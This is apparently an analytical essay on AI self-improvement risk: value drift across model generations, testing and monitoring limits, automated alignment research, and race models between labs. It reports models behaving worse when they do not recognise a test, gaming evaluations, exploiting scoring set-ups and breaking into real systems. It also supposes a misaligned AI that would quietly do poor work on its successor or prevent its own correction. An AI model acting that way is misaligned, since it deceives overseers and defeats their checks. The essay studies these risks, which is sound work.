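Small risks can add up over many generations. Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its aims intact, independently of the others. The chance that the aims survive fifty generations is then 0.99^50, or about 61%. At 99.9% per generation, it is about 95%. For the aims to have a 99% chance of surviving all fifty, the chance of failure in each generation would have to be about 1 in 5,000.

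The total risk of copying errors grows with the number of generations, however long each one takes. Fifty rounds of three months each would take more than twelve years. The three-month version of the earlier growth example needs only ten rounds to pass a 512-fold improvement, and if the aims have a 99% chance of surviving each round, they have about a 90% chance of surviving all ten. A fast takeoff with a few big steps is therefore less exposed to copying errors than one with many small steps, though each big step may well be riskier.

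The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent and permanent. The table shows some alternatives:

| Assumption | Chance that the fiftieth generation has the original aims |
|---|---|
| 1% error rate, no repairs | 61% |
| 1% error rate, and each faulty generation has a 10% chance of a repaired successor | 91% |
| 1% error rate, and each faulty generation has a 50% chance of a repaired successor | 98% |
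| 0.1% error rate that rises by a tenth every generation, no repairs | 30% |
| 1% chance of one flaw that all generations share, no other errors | 99% |

Whether an AI can repair flaws instead of passing them on to its successor matters a great deal, and there is some evidence that it can. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote most of the advice dataset that Kutasov and colleagues used, drafting each answer and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. The model trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved about 1% of the time, far less than Claude Sonnet 4 itself. When the answers were not rewritten, the rate was 19%. So a model can produce a successor that behaves better than it does, if it works from a written standard and not only from its own habits.

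In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers had reduced ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and flattery, and that their methods had done better than ideas from experienced human researchers. The agents' best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. However, Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

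Even with the 50% chance of repair in the table, the probability that none of the fifty generations ever goes wrong is still only 61%. A faulty generation might do lasting harm before anyone corrected its successor. It might also prevent the correction, as the misaligned agents do in Cotra's scenario, and the chance of repair would then fall when it was most needed.

Errors could compound for more ordinary reasons. A 99% fidelity might mean that each generation's aims shift by 1%, rather than that each generation has a 1% chance of complete failure. Fifty such shifts would typically add up to about 7% if their directions were random, because they would mostly cancel out, but to 50% if they all went the same way. If every generation's training rewards high scores slightly more than honesty, the shifts will tend to go the same way.

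The experiments on hidden traits suggest that traits would fade instead. In the work of Dubiński and colleagues, student models moved very roughly halfway toward their teachers. If half of a trait survived each generation, only about 3% would be left after five. Hidden misalignment would then fade, but so would good aims, unless developers trained each generation afresh. However, those experiments covered only a single step from teacher to student. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) contrasts them with research on model collapse, the gradual deterioration of models that train on the output of earlier models over many rounds. That research mostly measures the quality of models' output rather than their aims, so nobody yet has a good estimate of how well aims survive one generation, let alone fifty.

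### Would a misaligned AI hold back?

If an AI can't be sure that its successor will share its aims, a misaligned AI might not want to build one. Good suspected this in 1962, and the law professor Peter Salib argues it in full in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He notes that people worry about building an AI more capable than themselves because it may not share their aims, and argues that an AI considering whether to build a more capable AI is in the same position. Unless it has solved the alignment problem, its successor may have other aims and be strong enough to get its way.

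The same is true of an AI that modifies itself. If its aims changed, the new version would want to keep the new ones. Salib allows that an AI might see such a change coming and stop in time, but doubts that it could unless it had learned to read its own parameters in great detail.

Salib said on the Lawfare podcast that self-improvement is less dangerous than people usually think if AIs can recognise its risks before they are able to do it. That seems to be the order so far, because language models could explain the alignment problem quite well before they could do much AI research. But they already help to build their successors, and understanding the problem doesn't seem to have made them reluctant. Perhaps they don't have lasting aims to protect, in which case Salib's argument doesn't apply to them yet.

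Critics also point out that an AI can become more powerful without putting its aims at risk. It can run faster, get better tools or make more copies of itself, and millions of copies with unchanged aims would already be formidable. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. They suggest that an AI might come to understand its own parameters, or design a new kind of AI that is easier to understand. If so, its hesitation would last only until it had solved alignment for its own purposes, and its solution wouldn't necessarily help people.

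Competition weakens the argument further. A misaligned AI that refuses to help can't stop its company from building the next model, which probably won't share its aims. If it thinks that model has a 5% chance of sharing them, and a model it secretly helped shape would have a 30% chance, it does better by helping. Developers would also use whichever models were willing to help, so the models that cared least about keeping their aims might do most of the work.

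Salib's argument seems most useful as a reason to doubt that a misaligned AI would rewrite itself at the first opportunity. It gives much less reason to expect AI progress as a whole to slow. An aligned AI that doubted its successor would share its aims could tell its developers. A misaligned one would be more likely to stall quietly, for example by doing poor work on its successor's training, which its developers might easily mistake for an ordinary failure.

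## How much checking does each new generation need?

Nobody can prove that a large model's successor will have the right aims, so a careful developer has to test each generation before letting it work on the next. The developer needs to know what the new model can do, what it aims at, whether people can check its work, and whether its weights (its parameters) are safe from theft. All four get harder to establish as models improve. Some of the checks take a fixed amount of time, so they fill a growing share of the time each generation takes as the rest of AI research speeds up.

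Tests before public release come too late, because by then a model may have spent months inside the company writing code and training data for its successor. According to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), risks now emerge during development, and AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage them. Amodei has proposed requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security every time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Lifland supports this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), although he disagrees with Amodei about much else.

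### What gets harder

Measuring what a model can do gets harder as models approach full marks on existing tests. SWE-bench asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software, and Anthropic says models went from scores in the low single digits to nearly full marks in two years. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce the results of a published paper, they went from about 20% to nearly full marks in fifteen months. A model with nearly full marks could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. Harder tests take longer to make. For example, confirming that a task takes an expert a month requires paying an expert to work on it for that long.

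A developer can partly avoid the question of what a weak model aims to do by showing that the model couldn't carry out a harmful plan in secret even if it had one. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, therefore covers abilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways that people can't read, as well as the model's training data and environments. This argument weakens as those abilities grow, and the developer then has to show that the model has no harmful plan, which is much harder.

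According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the safety of advanced AI also depends increasingly on people being able to audit a model before they use it, monitor it at work and investigate if something goes wrong. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in pre-release tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

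Whoever steals a model's weights gets the model without having to do any of the checks. As models improve, they become more worth stealing, and thieves have better AI to help them. A model that works on its successor also needs access to some of the company's most sensitive computers. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the weights, according to a statement by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

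### Models that suspect a test

A test of a model's aims is most informative when the model behaves as it would in real use. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test for AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to measure how often this suspicion affected behavior in its audits of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of a test was connected to what the model did. This awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication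 of whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

Two attempts to measure the effect suggest that it can go in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises as a test could understate its cheating about fivefold.

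*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) examined six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its decisions substantially if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them substantially if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real work was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

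Hsu and Arnesen have started to track this gap directly. This seems sensible, but it works only for models already in use. Before a new model starts on its successor, there is no real work to compare with its test results. The developer has to assume that the gap is about the same as for an earlier model, but peralice's result suggests that it can change a lot between neighbouring versions.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated. They investigated an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. When they recreated the situation, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that such people were simulated. It also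 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

Passing an alignment test is weaker evidence that a model is aligned if the model recognised the test. In a made-up example, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is misaligned. An aligned model passes the test 95% of the time, whether or not it recognises it. A misaligned model passes 10% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and 80% of the time if it does. If the model passes without recognising the test, the chance that it is misaligned falls from 10% to about 1%. If it passes after recognising the test, the chance falls only to about 9%.

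### More work than people can review

Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code as they used to, but they can't read eight times as fast. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading other people's changes would need a full eight-hour workday to give eight times as much code the same attention.

Anthropic's AI reviewer caught only about a third of the bugs in the company's trial on past changes. Adding an equally good reviewer whose mistakes were unrelated to the first one's would raise that to about 56%. A second copy of the same model would probably add much less, because it would tend to miss the same bugs. The same problem arises when a model reviews code that a copy of it wrote.

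Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on those tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude's work has probably improved a great deal, but staff would also make fewer corrections if they had too much to read, and another Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

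People may also lose the ability to judge the work, though the evidence for this is anecdotal. One Anthropic employee hadn't written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A third regretted that people now ask Claude for the small favours they used to ask of each other. Those favours must also have taught them how their colleagues' systems worked. A company could keep some people writing and debugging code by hand to preserve these skills, but they would work more slowly than they could with AI.

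Finding out what models have already done can take a huge effort. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. The company had used AI agents for the search to save time, and they missed some of the relevant transcripts. In August it found a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found nothing else as serious. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed nearly 400 years of full-time work, so people already have to rely on AI for much of the checking.

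### Letting AI do the safety research

Many developers hope that AI will speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. They gave AI agents a problem that resembles the one people will face if they have to supervise AI systems cleverer than themselves. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and the question is how much of its full ability the student can show when it learns only from the teacher's partly wrong answers.

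The score is the share of the gap between teacher and student that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score when it trains on correct answers. For example, if the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the best possible score is 80%, a student that gets 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

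Wen and colleagues used two small open Qwen models, a teacher with about half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace and a different, vague suggestion about where to start, and they shared findings on a forum. They came up with ideas, ran experiments and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. They recovered 97% of the gap in a total of 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Without the different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered much less, though still almost three times as much as the people had.

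The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the two people would have worked for only 112 hours at eight hours a day, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods instead of looking for new ones. But a company can buy as many agent-hours as it likes at $22 each. The agents sometimes raised their score by exploiting the set-up instead of solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified the cases they detected.

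The results carried over only partly to other problems. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on a mathematics task and 47% on a coding task. Their second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They tried only one idea and suspect they didn't apply it well, but they also think the agents tend to find tricks that suit the particular models and data they work with. The agents in Anthropic's August experiments did better, since their best method also worked on a larger model.

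The experiment is good evidence that AI can do safety research quickly when there is a reliable score to improve. Anthropic chose the problem because it had such a score, and says most alignment problems are much less tidy. It adds that alignment research has this difficulty more often than capabilities research does. If so, AI will probably speed up building new models more than checking them.

Checking is harder when people can't judge the research. Wen and colleagues could calculate a score only because they had the correct answers and kept them from the agents. A developer whose AI is cleverer than its staff may have no correct answers to score against. It could choose a method that worked on problems people understand and hope that it also works on problems they don't. That may be the best option available, but the result with Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a method can stop working after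 a much smaller change.

Anthropic suggests that people could use a general solution to the weak-teacher problem to train agents to judge less tidy aspects of research, such as whether a project is well planned. People might then need to check only the first step. But a flaw in that step would also affect the agents that did the rest of the judging, and by then people might be unable to spot it.

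So far people can follow the agents' ideas. Wen and colleagues spent far less time verifying the ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect the ideas to become harder to follow if developers reward agents only for results, and they suggest also training agents to make their work understandable. Anthropic calls this danger "alien science". An idea may be right even if people can't understand it, but they would have to trust an AI's judgment that it is, and the safety research was supposed to establish whether they can.

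### When checking takes longer than building

Suppose a full assessment always takes 45 days, and the company doesn't use a new model until the assessment is complete. The table shows what happens as AI speeds up model building.

| Time to build a model | Whole cycle | Share spent on assessment | Cycle compared with no assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 135 days | 33% | 1.5 times as long |
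| 30 days | 75 days | 60% | 2.5 times as long |
| 10 days | 55 days | 82% | 5.5 times as long |

The assessment is equally careful in every row, but it slows the company much more in the last one. Skipping it would let the company produce new generations 1.5 times as fast if each build takes 90 days, and 5.5 times as fast if each takes 10. The temptation to skip the assessment therefore grows as models become more capable, and a mistake with a more capable model would also do more harm.

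A company that keeps to the 45-day assessment gets some protection, because the assessment sets, in Ord's terms, a minimum generation time. Even if building a model took no time, the company could complete only about eight rounds a year, though each could still bring a very large jump.

AI could shorten the assessment too. Suppose AI can do half of the 45 days' work ten times as fast, and the other half needs people. The assessment then takes about 25 days, which is still 71% of the cycle when building takes 10 days. To get the share back to a third, the company would have to finish the whole assessment in five days, including the parts that need human judgement. It is hard to see how people could do that without handing most of the judgement to AI as well.

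The figures overstate how much research time a company would lose, because its staff can keep working during an assessment with the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. The estimate of how much checking is needed may also be too high, since a small update might need only a few days. But many small updates can add up to a large change, so the developer would still need a full assessment from time to time. And 45 days may be too short for a model that can do tasks lasting weeks, if the testers want to watch it finish more than one of them.

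Yudkowsky proposed an early form of this idea in 2001 and called it a "controlled ascent". A self-improving AI whose abilities had begun to rise quickly would hold itself back until its programmers had caught up with the work on its goals. But the AI has to agree to wait, so the scheme is least reliable when the AI's goals are wrong. At present people still decide whether to wait, because an AI can't train its successor without a company's chips, and the company can refuse to start the training run.

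### How much time is enough?

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn much more from today's models than from those of 2023. If he is right, a year's delay helps more the closer models are to those levels. But a company that waits until the last moment to delay may misjudge when that is if its tests no longer measure capability well.

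In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) doubt that Amodei's proposals in their current form would gain even one extra year before artificial superintelligence (ASI). Their result comes from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so it shares that model's uncertainties.

The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown of a year or two would be far too short. Lifland writes that it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. He and his colleagues don't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the safety work. He calls the companies' plans for aligning one "nebulous".

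Part of this disagreement may be about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and each year of safety work halves what remains. Two years would reduce the risk to 5%, but getting it below 0.1% would take about eight. Two people could therefore agree about how fast safety research progresses and still ask for very different delays, if one wanted to reduce the risk greatly and the other wanted to make it very small. However, Lifland thinks Amodei believes that a slowdown within the United States could probably make the risk very small too, so they also seem to disagree about how hard the problem is.

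Nobody knows whether the risk would fall by half each year, or at any other steady rate. It might fall quickly while researchers fixed known faults in training, then hardly at all until someone found a way to tell an aligned model from one that only behaves well in tests. The experiments with automated researchers make the optimistic view somewhat more plausible for problems where results can be scored, but give it little support for other problems. If those other problems matter most, Lifland's estimate of many years seems more reasonable. He adds that the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so a delay that long would probably require an international agreement.

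## Why might a careful developer be overtaken?

A company that thoroughly tests every generation of its AI spends time that a less careful rival can use to build the next one. If better AI also speeds up research, the rival's extra generations help it build later ones sooner, and the company that tests least may get furthest. Companies can foresee this, so even one that would rather go slowly has a reason to hurry.

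At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government in a letter to support ways of slowing AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

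### What a lead is worth

When research speeds up, a three-month lead means a bigger gap in ability. The table shows that gap, measured in months of progress at today's pace, for a rival that follows the leader's path three months behind.

| Situation | Gap in ability |
|---|---|
| Both advance at today's pace | 3 months |
| Both advance ten times as fast | 30 months |
| Both advance ten times as fast, and the rival can copy everything the leader knew a month ago | 10 months |
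| After the tenfold period, progress falls back to twice today's pace for three months | 6 months |
| After the tenfold period, progress stops at a ceiling for three months | none |

Thirty months is a long time in this field. The time horizon of Anthropic's best models went from minutes to hours in less than that. A company that far ahead might be able to make its lead permanent, which is why Ord thinks self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But the lead lasts only while progress stays fast and the company's discoveries stay secret.

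The lead is still three months in the second row, and testing uses up that time. Suppose the leader stops all other work for a 45-day assessment of each generation, while a rival skips assessments altogether. The rival gains 45 days per generation and catches up after two. That takes nine months if building a model takes 90 days, and less than four months if it takes 10. Faster research therefore makes the lead more valuable, but also causes a careful company to lose it sooner.

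### Racing to the precipice

The best-known mathematical version of the argument is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI and Society* published in 2016. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum µ (mu). Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).

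The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

µ describes how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, which counts for little if capabilities range up to 10 and for nearly everything if they range up to 0.1.

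Take two teams with e and µ both equal to 1, and suppose that neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. This sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Here it is

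s = µ / (e · n) = 1 / (1 × 2) = 50%

so the chance of disaster is also 50%. To see why neither team wants to move, suppose one of them lowers its safety by one percentage point. Its chance of winning rises by about one point, but half of its wins end in disaster, so it gains about half a point of success. It also loses one point of safety in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which costs half a point. The gain and the loss cancel out.

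Each team succeeds 25% of the time at this equilibrium. If both chose total safety, each would succeed 50% of the time and there would be no disasters. But if one team is totally safe, the other can raise its chance of success to 54% by cutting its safety to about 82%, which lowers the safe team's chance to 33%. A totally safe team would win one race in eight against a rival at 50% safety.

Better information changes the equilibrium. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

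s = x / (en − e + 1)

which is x/2 in the example. Weak teams cut the most corners because they have little chance otherwise. The winner's average capability is 2/3, so its average safety is 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67%.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. When e is 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 can set its safety level no higher than 20%, because any more caution would let a rival with no precautions overtake it. The average lead between two teams is 1/3, so the chance of disaster is again 67%.

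The paper's formulas give these results for some other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | Disaster if each team knows its own | Disaster if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk of disaster, and so does a bigger role for skill. More teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, if µ is 10, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

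Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised by how information affects safety in their model. The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor anyone else's. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capabilities or everyone's depends on e and µ. If this held for AI, publishing test scores could make the race more dangerous.

### When the leader can lose

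The team with the highest score always wins in that model, however small its margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where e is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is how decisive the race is. With a margin of 0.2, state 1 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues it always wins, which corresponds to an infinite m.

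More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners brings a surer reward. Emery-Xu and colleagues disagree with the earlier paper about the effect of information. When states learn about each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, or drastically cut safety to win if they find they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only in a very decisive race. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own as long as m, the measure of decisiveness, is below about 6. They agree with the earlier paper that not knowing even one's own capability is at least as safe as knowing it.

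Their historical example is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, hoping the United States would give up. The Americans believed they were behind and sped up instead. By 1961 they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

It is unclear how decisive an AI race would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as the route to the goal gets clearer, and AI developers now have a fairly settled way of turning chips and research into better models. A fast takeoff would probably make the race even more decisive by turning a small lead into a large gap in ability. In that case, the older, more pessimistic result about information could apply after all.

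In another version of the race model, the loser can also cause a disaster. Each side then takes less care, because its caution holds back only itself while both sides share the benefit. With maximum enmity, equal weight on both sides' safety and no information, the equilibrium safety level is half what it would be if only the winner's safety counted. This version seems closer to the situation with AI, since several companies already run very capable systems.

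Robert Trager, one of the three, has worked on related models in which a state's position matters. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. A more hostile state that is close behind uses it without waiting, and the shared risk falls if that state catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural support. It reports that participants who were behind in a simple race game chose unsafe development more often, and that they also reacted to what their opponent had just done. However, players in a game risk much less than a company does.

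Progress in safety research may help less than one would hope. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which describes another of Trager's models, explains that competing companies may respond to a safety breakthrough by building riskier systems than before. This can cancel the whole benefit, unless the companies are already building systems about as powerful as they can.

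In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds a milder version of this effect. In his model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. At the pace of an unrestrained race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and brings a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are assumptions Gan took from an AI Futures Project example. If safety research produced knowledge 25% faster and the companies kept to the same pace, the risk would fall to 63%. But they would use some of the extra safety to go faster, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

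### How close the competitors are

American AI companies had only short leads over one another in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in early June, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.6 about a month later, according to 凤凰网. Fortune (2026) reported that US officials found GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. Release dates are only a rough guide to the size of a lead, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them, but the officials' finding also suggests a gap of months at most.

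The lead also changed hands. In the summer Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that his company had fallen behind where it wanted to be in products and pretraining research. At the time, Anthropic's annualised revenue was over $65 billion and OpenAI's was about $40 billion. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Within weeks it accounted for about 13% of business spending on AI in one payment company's data, against about 8% for Claude Fable, according to IT之家's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对OpenAI竞争压力* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. If self-improvement already strongly favoured the leader, we would expect its lead to grow. But AI may still have contributed too little to research to have that effect, so this is weak evidence about a race in which AI does nearly all the work.

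The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. Axios reported in July that the Chinese models were closing the gap, and that American companies and policymakers feared a slowdown would let China take the lead. The short lag limits what one careful company can achieve by withholding an ability. If open models are six months behind, everyone will have that ability about six months later.

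Some of the leaders' work reaches competitors through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In September it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a filter meant to detect such attempts, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, an article in the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (2026). Theft of a model's weights would be more serious, because the thief would get a complete copy at once.

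Both kinds of copying make a lead less valuable, which gives companies less reason to race for one. In Gan's model, companies that published every finding immediately would slow down to the pace that a common rule would set, since none could get ahead. Real copying is much slower and less complete than that, and it works badly on the models that matter most for self-improvement, because outsiders can't query a model that a company uses only internally. Copying also doesn't supply chips, so a competitor that stole a model but had a tenth of the leader's computing power could run only a tenth as many AI researchers. The leader would pull ahead again if it kept its next model secret.

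### What companies did when a rival moved first

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training without an agreement between them. OpenAI paused for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In August, the technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull in new releases to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake.

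The lull ended with GPT-6 Astra. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Eight days later, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new model in response to Astra while it prepared to sell shares to the public. Some investors were already reassessing its position in the business market. The company was still evaluating the new model's safety, so it had not simply given in to the pressure. On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other, prompting Nolan (2026) to ask in *What AI slowdown?* whether they were in a race to the bottom.

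A week after that, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had got worse at reporting its own actions truthfully and at staying within what the user had authorised. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, on the same day.

So companies do sometimes give up weeks of training, or a whole release, while a close competitor carries on. That is more restraint than the simplest racing argument predicts. But both pauses were short and followed embarrassing incidents that gave the companies their own reasons to stop. We don't know whether either company would have paused for six months, or without an incident.

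Anthropic has also made some of its caution depend on its rivals. It used to promise to delay AI that might cause a catastrophe, but according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, the revised promise applies only while the company believes it has "a significant lead". Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level rises and falls with its lead when everyone's capability is known.

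A lead can therefore give a company time for safety work, as people who want careful companies to be in front often argue. But the company has to know how big its lead is, which is hard when rivals keep models private. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models that outsiders had not seen. A leader that overestimates its rivals will stop testing too soon, much as the Americans rushed to build missiles when they overestimated the Soviets. One that underestimates its rivals may not find out until it has been overtaken.

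### Is an unsafe win worth having?

Racing to build an AI that would probably kill everyone, including the company that won, looks irrational for every company, so perhaps those that understood the danger would stop.

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* do understand it. They value a disaster at zero but race anyway, because with enmity at 1 they also value losing at zero. An enmity of 1 seems far too high for businesses. A company whose rival builds a safe superintelligence loses a lot of money, but its staff and their families survive. In the two-team example without information, halving enmity removes the risk entirely. Between governments, enmity may be much closer to 1. Amodei, for example, writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

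Fudenberg and Koh examine what purely selfish firms would do. In their model, two firms develop a technology until they choose to stop, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm compares the growth in profits from going a little further with the added risk. If another month of work would raise all its future profits by 8% while its rival stood still, but carry a 5% chance of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the chance of disaster is 10%, it prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too.

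If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point. But if news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both can go on until the disaster happens, even though each would have preferred that both stop. Somewhat faster news can make this worse, because each firm is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

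A second paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models firms that can pause and restart while safety research advances steadily. If the danger is high enough, the firms no longer race forever. In one equilibrium, the leader advances a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up. If the danger is low, the firms race. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models for a while, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

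So shared danger can restrain rivals who don't care about anyone else, but only if they recognise it. The firms in these models agree exactly on how big the danger is, while real companies disagree. Suppose three companies put the chance of disaster from the next step at 1%, 10% and 30%. The second and third might stop, but the first would probably go on, exposing everyone to whatever the true risk was. The more companies there are, the more likely it is that at least one badly underestimates the danger.

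In Gan's model, a company also achieves little by slowing down alone. If one company slowed to the pace that would be best for all three, the other two would slow only part of the way, and risk would fall much less than if all three slowed to that pace.

### The race to the top

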